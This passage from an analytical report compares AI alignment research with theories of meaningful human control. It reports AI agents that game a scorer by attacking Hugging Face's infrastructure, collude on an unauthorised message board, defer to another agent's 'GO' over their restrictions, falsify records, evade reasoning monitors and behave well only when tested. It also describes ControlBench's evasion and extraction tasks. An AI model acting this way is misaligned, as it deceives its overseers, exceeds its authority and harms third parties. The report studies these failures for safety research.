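- Interruptibility: a stop order halts the work in time, and the agent does not carry on by another route or through another agent.
- Runtime enforceability: the software around the model enforces limits during use, for instance by blocking a payment, instead of relying on training.
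- Persistence: a restriction still holds many steps later.
- Auditability: the system records interventions so that people can inspect them afterwards.

These properties give an agent a narrow kind of tracking. A stop order is about as proximal as a reason can be, and a controllable agent must obey it whether or not there is a good reason for it. The purchasing agent might have all five properties and still buy the wrong foam, because nobody at the firm knew it needed to be stopped.

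### What ControlBench measures

To support their argument, Li and colleagues built ControlBench, a set of 900 risky tasks for agents. It has 150 tasks in each of six categories:

- gaining lasting unauthorised access to a system
- tampering with software that others depend on
- running unauthorised code
- extracting hidden instructions
- evading rules or monitoring
- gathering information about internal systems

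Each task combines a goal with a restriction, such as a stop condition or a limit on permissions, and specifies what counts as breaking the restriction. Language models generated and filtered the candidate tasks, and people revised them and made the final selection.

Li and colleagues tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in isolated containers containing fake passwords. They compared the plain agent with two versions that had extra safeguards. SafeSkills used publicly available safety instructions. AutoSkills automatically selected relevant safety instructions and added new ones based on sessions that had gone wrong. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent failed, overall and in the two worst categories.

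| Agent | All tasks | Gathering internal information | Gaining lasting access |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguards | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| SafeSkills | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| AutoSkills | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

The better of the two safeguards prevented only about 45 failures in 900 tasks. AutoSkills did no better than the fixed instructions, even though it could learn from earlier tasks in the same test. Li and colleagues report that in many failures the agent acknowledged the restriction and still made progress towards the forbidden result.

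Even this small improvement may be partly due to differences in the set-up. The plain agent had up to 900 seconds for each session and eight retries, compared with 600 seconds and five retries for the other two, and it ran in a different computing environment. The other two could have completed fewer harmful tasks because they had less time.

The failure rate is also a doubtful measure of controllability. Li and colleagues say it measures failure to yield to authority, but the model that judged the sessions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, was asked to decide whether the agent's behaviour was harmful, not whether it obeyed an order. As they describe the procedure, the agent receives the whole task at the start and works on it without a person stepping in partway through. An agent might therefore fail many tasks and still stop at once when told to. An agent that did nothing would score perfectly,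 although their definition requires a controllable system to remain useful.

The benchmark is therefore good evidence that safety instructions add little protection against harmful requests, at least for this agent and a model that OpenAI has since replaced. It is weaker evidence for the paper's main claim, that an aligned agent may not stop when told to. A more direct test would interrupt agents during harmless work, such as ordering suitable foam, and record what they do after the stop order.

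Li and colleagues recommend an architecture in which a separate layer of software checks each action before it happens, but they did not build it. They accept that such controls could block legitimate work and that badly governed override powers would create new risks.

### Control theory and the alignment control stack

Engineers have a much older theory of control, which they use to keep aircraft level and chemical plants at the right temperature. It describes a system by its state, the adjustments a controller can make, the disturbances that affect it and an objective. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that alignment research should use this theory more. He thinks the field relies too heavily on observations of particular models, which makes its results hard to generalise, and has no common way of describing how different safeguards affect each other.

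In one of his examples, a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) determine a score, such as how toxic its answers are. Simplified to a single weight *w*, the example becomes:

*w*(next) = *w* − *u* + noise

*y* = *cw* + noise

Here *u* is the controller's correction, *y* is the score and *c* is how strongly the weight affects the score. Suppose *c* is 1, the target score is 1, the weight starts at 5 and there is no noise. A controller that removes half the remaining gap at each step moves the weight to 3, then 2, then 1.5. With noise, a controller that sees only the score has to estimate the weight first. For simple systems like this one, the best strategy is provably to make the best possible estimate and then correct as if it were exact.

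Language models have billions of weights, which affect their output nonlinearly, but Perrier argues that some branches of control theory are designed for uncertain and complicated systems, and that even a rough model can provide useful bounds on the risk. This is a reasonable hope, but his paper illustrates it with toy models and does not derive a bound for a real one.

He also considers the objection that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and answers that this applies to every method of optimisation. That is true, but someone else still has to choose the target. If the reasons behind the target change, a controller like this won't respond until someone changes the target itself. A purchasing agent held to a cost target would go on cutting costs after the firm started selling to schools, so it would fail the tracking condition.

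To show how safeguards fit together, Perrier divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, which he calls the alignment control stack.

| Layer | Example of a control |
|---|---|
| 1. Physical infrastructure | Scheduling work on the chips |
| 2. System software | Isolating a program from the rest of the computer |
| 3. AI framework | Capping the size of each training adjustment |
| 4. Model architecture | Removing less important parts of the network |
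| 5. Training process | Selecting the data and the objective |
| 6. Behavioural output | Passing uncertain answers to a person |
| 7. Interpretability | Changing an internal component that causes bad behaviour |
| 8. Preference and reward | Training on people's judgments of answers |
| 9. Multi-agent and social | Setting rules for dealings between agents |
| 10. Societal impact | Laws and independent audits |

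The layers affect one another. Bad training data in layer 5 can undermine a good filter in layer 6, and harm that people notice in layer 10 may require changes to the data or the architecture. The stack resembles the Delft theorists' view that control belongs to the whole system, not only to the person operating it. But Perrier aims to help engineers combine safeguards, whereas the Delft theorists want to know who remains responsible.

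### Who understands the system and answers for it

Gabriel asks who has the right to choose an AI's principles, whereas the tracing condition requires that someone involved in designing or using the system understand it. A parliament might have the right to choose the principles without understanding much about the system.

Vigilance comes closest to the understanding that tracing requires, but a manager who cancels every order counts as vigilant even if she knows nothing about foam or the agent. Carey and Everitt do remark that more controllable AI makes it easier to hold designers and users accountable. It may, but whether it is fair to blame a particular user also depends on what she could have known.

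Li and colleagues want logs that help people attribute decisions after something has gone wrong, a goal close to one of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' four properties. In Li and colleagues' framework, though, "authority" is a ranking of control signals. They leave open who may send those signals, which they call a governance challenge. Under Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule about authority and ability, a firm should not give the override to someone who cannot tell when to use it.

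*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns duties more fully than Li and colleagues do. Under its principle of interruptibility, human operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. Developers should build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, and deployers should decide when to intervene. Whoever controls the agent's environment, which may be the deployer, the platform provider or both, has to undo the agent's effects when necessary. But this party may have the technical means to do so without understanding what the agent has done. For example, the provider of a purchasing platform could cancel an order without knowing that the foam was meant for schools.

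Perrier puts accountability in the top layer of his stack, among the purposes of legislation. He claims that one advantage of the stack is that specialists can design the controls for one layer without working through all the details of the layers beneath. This is a sensible way to organise engineering, but it can recreate the problem in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's weapon example, where the programmers knew the weapon's limits but the commanders decided where to use it. Everyone working on the purchasing agent could do their own job well, and still nobody might know both that it ignores fire standards and that the foam it buys is going into school chairs.

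## Whether the two literatures should be joined

If nobody in a firm knows both what the agent ignores and where the foam goes, the firm needs someone who looks at the machine and the people together, but that doesn't mean the two fields of research should merge. People disagree about whether responsibility still matters once an AI is well-intentioned and correctable, and whether the Delft conditions are specific enough to guide the design of AI systems. They also disagree about whether anyone can check tracking in an AI that may behave well only when watched, and about what the drawbacks of a merger would be.

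### Responsibility when the AI means well

Suppose the purchasing agent is intent-aligned and corrigible, but misreads one data sheet in ten thousand and then orders dangerous foam. An alignment researcher could say that the firm should work on the error rate, and that a theory of who is to blame will not help.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, two philosophers of responsibility, have come close to agreeing that the literatures should be joined. In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), they argued that the debate should move from responsibility gaps to what they call control gaps. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) restate the argument in *Artificial agents* and apply it to organisations as well as machines. By "moral control" they mean the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. An agent has a control gap if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should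 have, or should at least imitate. The gap can exist before any accident, for example if nobody has trained a machine for a possible emergency. The machine's designers, makers and regulators have a duty to close the gap by reducing the risk to a morally acceptable level.

They also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. On their definition, a gap exists when an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, but nobody can blame any human for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and nobody can have a reason to do the impossible. So it must be possible to blame someone.

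Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people believe in responsibility gaps because they overlook two possibilities. A harm may be an accident, as when the sun dazzles a careful, sober driver. Or someone less directly involved may be to blame, such as a person who sabotaged a car that someone else was driving when it crashed. Sparrow had pointed out that a human who did what his imagined weapon did would face a war crimes charge. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine without moral agency is more like a young child, whom nobody blames.

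The contradiction depends on how Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define a responsibility gap, and they acknowledge that other useful conceptions exist. If a gap is instead a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, blame need not be fitting, so an unlucky harm can leave a gap without contradiction. People can then still disagree about whether anything is missing when nobody is to blame. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp proposes replacing the concept with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

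Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's positive proposal is more useful than their attack on the concept. If the purchasing agent places 60 orders a day for 250 days a year, and one in ten thousand is dangerous, it places three dangerous orders every two years. Even if a human buyer places twice as many, the agent could still be too risky to use on their view, because the acceptable risk may be lower for a machine. People forgive flaws that are part of being human. If the acceptable rate is one in a hundred thousand, or about one dangerous order every seven years, the agent has a control gap, and someone has a duty to close it.

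They suggest four ways of closing such gaps. Designers can try to make the artificial agent a moral agent, give its operators meaningful human control, or surround it with safety barriers, and regulators can limit where and how people use it. Alignment would fit this list because it brings a machine closer to imitating moral control, and an off switch would fit as a kind of safety barrier. An alignment researcher could therefore accept the whole list without asking who satisfies the tracing condition.

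*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from Delft, criticises this kind of move. It calls dismissing the gap as a false problem "deflationism", and expecting new technical or legal tools to solve it by themselves "solutionism". Several forms of responsibility are at stake, and a lower accident rate does not provide all of them. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* starts from the victims and asks how they can make sense of what happened to them. A parent whose child was burned in a school fire may not care that the foam was a one-in-a-hundred-thousand mistake. On Baum and colleagues' account, the manager would still owe her an explanation.

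Hindriks and Veluwenkamp are closer to the Delft theorists than their criticism suggests. They blame people who neglect the duty to close control gaps, and that duty is a responsibility. A corrigible agent also needs someone to notice when it goes wrong and correct it. So responsibility adds something even when the AI's goals are good, and the remaining dispute is about harms that occur after everyone has done their duty.

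Researchers could test part of this by comparing firms that use the same agent with the same safeguards, where only some firms name a person who must answer for its mistakes. If the firms that named someone had no fewer accidents, the case that responsibility helps prevent them would be much weaker. Accident figures would not settle the parent's claim to an explanation, because that claim is moral.

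### Whether engineers can build to the Delft conditions

The philosopher Scott Robbins thinks people use the phrase "meaningful human control" as if its meaning were obvious. In *The many meanings of meaningful human control*, he examines each word separately. "Meaningful" can describe the control, the people who have it, or the things in life that people should keep under their own control. "Human" can refer to who is in control or to a humanlike style of control. "Control" can be over the training data, the inputs or the outputs, and the designer, operator, government and people affected may each need a different kind.

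An engineer who had to put the purchasing agent under meaningful human control could therefore build an approval button for the manager, let the schools see which foam the agent had chosen, or leave the choice of fabrics to the firm's designers because they find that part of the work rewarding. Each option fits one reading of the phrase and would not help much if the firm needed a different reading.

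Robbins distinguishes several readings of "meaningful human control" without claiming that any one is correct. The Delft theory chooses among them by tying control to reasons and understanding, so his analysis is a bigger problem for the slogan than for the theory. But the theory does not specify whose reasons count, and engineers cannot test whether a system tracks the relevant reasons until someone decides whose reasons those are.

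Kozlovski raised a different difficulty in 2025: reasons sometimes do not settle what to do. Suppose one foam supplier is cheaper and another trains local apprentices, and the manager's reasons favour neither. If she considered them exactly equal, an extra 1% discount from the cheaper supplier would settle the choice, but it does not. Tracking her reasons therefore does not determine which supplier the agent should choose. Yet if it chooses the cheaper one every week for a year, it will have decided what kind of firm she runs.

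The tracing condition may help more here. A manager who tells the agent to choose at random when her reasons leave the choice open is responsible for what it picks, like Fischer and Ravizza's coin-tosser. If the agent instead always prefers the cheaper supplier because its training rewarded savings, and she does not know this, nobody has made the decision. Designers could require the agent to report these open cases. But an agent with a strong learned preference for savings may not identify them as open, so designers would also need to know what it is trying to do.

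Delft theorists have a good reason not to settle every detail in advance, since the right answer for a weapon may be wrong for a hiring program. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' four properties and Baum and colleagues' agenda show how people might settle the details for a particular use. Alignment researchers have a similar problem with both Carey and Everitt's exact conditions and Christiano's loose definition.

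A simple trial would show whether the tracking and tracing conditions are precise enough to use in certifying a product. Two teams could receive the same agent, its records and a list of whose reasons count, and judge separately whether it meets both conditions. If they agreed hardly more often than chance, the conditions might still be useful for thinking about a design, but a regulator could not rely on them.

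### Tracking in an AI that notices tests

GPT-6.2 Astra showed signs of recognising tests. A purchasing agent that also recognised tests, and rejected unsafe foam only when it thought somebody was checking, would appear to respond to the manager's reasons at every inspection.

Tracking works well as a definition in this case. The agent responds to the wrong cue, like the classifier that relied on snow to recognise wolves, so it fails the condition even if it passes every inspection. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* reads the 2018 condition even more strictly, as requiring a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably responsive" to human moral reasons. On that reading, an agent whose good behaviour nobody can verify fails even if it is sincere. This matches Anthropic's caution about motives that nobody can yet verify, but it may leave no highly capable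 agent under meaningful human control.

A sceptic can accept all this and still object that the definition gives nobody a way to check whether an agent meets it. Suppose one agent in ten is deceptive and behaves well only when it notices a test, while the others always behave well. If a deceptive agent fails to notice one test in fifty and misbehaves then, it has a 13% chance of passing 100 tests. A buyer who sees 100 clean results should then lower her estimate that her agent is deceptive from 10% to about 1.5%. If deceptive agents notice every test, her estimate should stay at 10%. She cannot tell from the results alone which of these situations she is in.

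A better experiment would vary the reason and the signs of checking separately. The table gives invented results for the share of orders in which the agent rejects cheap foam that fails the fire standard.

| Use of the foam | Signs that someone is checking | No such signs |
|---|---|---|
| School chairs, where the standard applies | 98% | 60% |
| Packing material, where it does not | 5% | 5% |

When someone appears to be checking, the agent's rejection rate falls by 93 percentage points once the reason for rejecting the foam is removed. When no one does, it falls by only 55 points, so the agent responds partly to the fire standard and partly to signs of being checked. An alignment researcher would probably look first at the 38-point difference in the top row. The bottom row, which comes from the idea of tracking, also matters, because an agent that rejected all cheap foam would look safe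 without responding to any reason.

The weakness of this experiment is that an agent may suspect a test because nobody seems to be checking. Researchers would then need evidence from inside the model, such as its written reasoning. That evidence is also imperfect, because GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes evaded monitors that read its reasoning. So the tracking condition still defines what to look for, but human control theorists have few tools for finding it and would have to borrow them from alignment research.

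A test that OpenAI ran after its agents broke into Hugging Face shows how much a model's surroundings matter. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. The two set-ups differ in more than how closely anyone watches, so the result does not show that the model behaves well only when observed. It does support the Delft theorists' view that people should judge the whole system, since the same model may fail the tracking condition in one set-up and come much closer to meeting it in another. An alignment researcher would worry that the tendency is still in the model and will return when somebody runs it without those protections.

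### What a merger would gain or lose

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish three ways of bridging AI ethics and AI safety: connecting the communities, reconciling their moral and political outlooks, and working on problems that both fields share. They argue only for the last. They think connecting the communities may not be feasible, because the fields have different priorities and funders. It may not be desirable either, because a forced synthesis would reduce the variety that separate lines of inquiry preserve. Researchers who ignore the other field can also avoid divisive arguments, protect their funding from political fights and concentrate on concrete goals.

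The value of variety depends on whether the fields make different mistakes. If two inspectors each miss one dangerous order in ten, and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only one in a hundred. If both learned from the same manual and miss the same orders, the second inspector adds nothing. Merging the fields could likewise lead their researchers to miss the same problems. Human control theorists might come to judge agents only by whether they obey stop orders, and not ask whether the person giving the orders understands what she is stopping. Alignment researchers might accept a named person in charge as a substitute for finding out what the AI is trying to do.

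But separate fields can waste effort on the same work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers who don't engage with each other's fields may reinvent each other's concepts and overlook problems that lie between the fields. Baum and colleagues give a small example of near-duplication in research on oversight. Singh and Szajnfarber's "human over the loop", Baum and Laux's "anticipatory" oversight, and a recommendation from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany all put human control before the agent acts. According to Baum and colleagues, none of the three worked out which reasons the agent should follow, or on whose authority.

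Li and colleagues, who argue that alignment is not enough for safety, name interruptibility and AI control as the closest earlier ideas to their own. Both ideas belong to alignment research, although the Delft theorists had been writing about human authority over running systems since 2018.

It is harder to show that working together produces better results. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found few papers that bridge the fields, but their count does not show whether those papers solved anything that separate research would have missed. Before selling an agent, a company could ask a human control team, an alignment team and two mixed teams of the same size to test it, and record the serious faults each team found. If the two specialist teams together found as many as the two mixed teams, the fields would lose little by staying apart and comparing results at the end.

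Until someone tries to join the two theories, sharing problems while keeping the theories separate seems the best option. It can expose problems that neither field covers, and it keeps two groups who are likely to make different mistakes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest workshops built around disagreement, joint attempts to make systems fail, and evaluations that both sides design. They also warn that people may invoke the other field's concerns as cover without changing how they work.

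### The Hugging Face break-in under both frameworks

On 26 August, OpenAI and METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, each published findings on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Neither organisation analysed it with the Delft theory, so the comparison that follows is this report's own.

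The agents were supposed to work separately on security exercises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had been given impossible exercises by mistake. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that these made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on the board.

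METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could get credit for impossible exercises. They wrongly believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI says most of them already had the correct answer, so the attack gained them nothing.

An alignment researcher would say that the agents were not intent-aligned because, unlike the assistant who buys apples by mistake, many of them knew that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often recognised that their behaviour was unintended. Some had ethical doubts, and one refused to take part, but these doubts rarely changed what the agents did.

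It is less clear whether the agents were corrigible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face locked out the last of the agents, so nobody at OpenAI ordered them to stop during the attack. But Soares and colleagues also wanted a corrigible agent to report a broken safety measure. METR searched all its transcripts and found at most six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it did so. One agent thought that reporting was not its task, and others saw no way to report. The lack of a reporting route was partly OpenAI's failure.

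The agents did accept correction from each other. They invented rules for pausing and vetoing actions, and many followed them. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it thought the next step was unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO". It treated a fellow agent as able to authorise the attack. Commenters on Christiano's post had asked whom an AI should be corrigible to. In this case agents deferred to other agents, which nobody at OpenAI had chosen.

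This account of the agents leaves out the people who kept the tests running. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. The table combines the dates from OpenAI's summary and its technical report.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | Leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
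| 27 June | An alert led responders to a test in which agents were using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service | They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

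A Delft theorist would say that tracing had failed, because some people knew that the agents were cooperating in ways nobody had allowed, while others decided whether the tests would go on. Knowledge and authority were divided in the same way between the programmers and commanders in the weapon example. This judgement relies on OpenAI's account of its own conduct, which does not identify the people involved and leaves open whether someone understood the danger and was overruled.

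The division did not necessarily create a responsibility gap. OpenAI chose to run the tests without its usual safeguards, and it wrote that the incident should never have happened. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would probably find control gaps in both the agents and the company. One of their examples of a badly organised institution is one where information passed on by a member never arrives where it is needed. But a company's general admission does not satisfy the tracing condition, which only a particular person can meet.

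The Delft theory does less to explain why the agents behaved as they did. They tracked an imaginary scorer instead of OpenAI's reasons for running the test. Under the theory, a faulty program that sends requests to the wrong server also fails at tracking, but it needs a very different remedy. The program will not look for a way around the repair, whereas these agents often reasoned about how to get past automatic security checks. METR found small-scale falsification of records in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A person who relied on those records to satisfy the tracing condition would have understood less than she thought.

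The theory also assumes that someone designs or deploys the system people have to understand. Nobody at OpenAI designed a collective of 1,200 cooperating agents, and someone who understood each agent perfectly might still not have predicted what they would do together.

Monitoring is an obvious remedy from the alignment side. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is a strong argument for monitoring, though the estimate was made with hindsight. Monitoring also has limits, since responders followed the June alert to the right test and still let the test continue.

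OpenAI has since changed its procedure for the most serious alerts, so that responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown. A Delft theorist could accept a shutdown with no person involved at that moment, as long as somebody understands the shutdown rule and will answer for it.

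OpenAI concludes in its summary that companies must ensure their systems "always remain under meaningful human control", but it does not define the phrase. Robbins's questions apply directly. The people with control could be the researchers running a test, the staff who answer alerts or the leaders who approve a restart. They could also include Hugging Face, which had no say in a test that reached its servers.

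The investigations were divided much as the literatures are. Shortly after OpenAI disclosed its role, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It wanted investigators to establish which "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment had produced those motives. OpenAI then admitted investigators to its premises for six days, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that they called often unreliable. They studied the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation, but their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation process and planned remedies. OpenAI is itself still reviewing how its staff respond to alignment incidents, which is the part of the failure that a Delft theorist would most want an outsider to examine.
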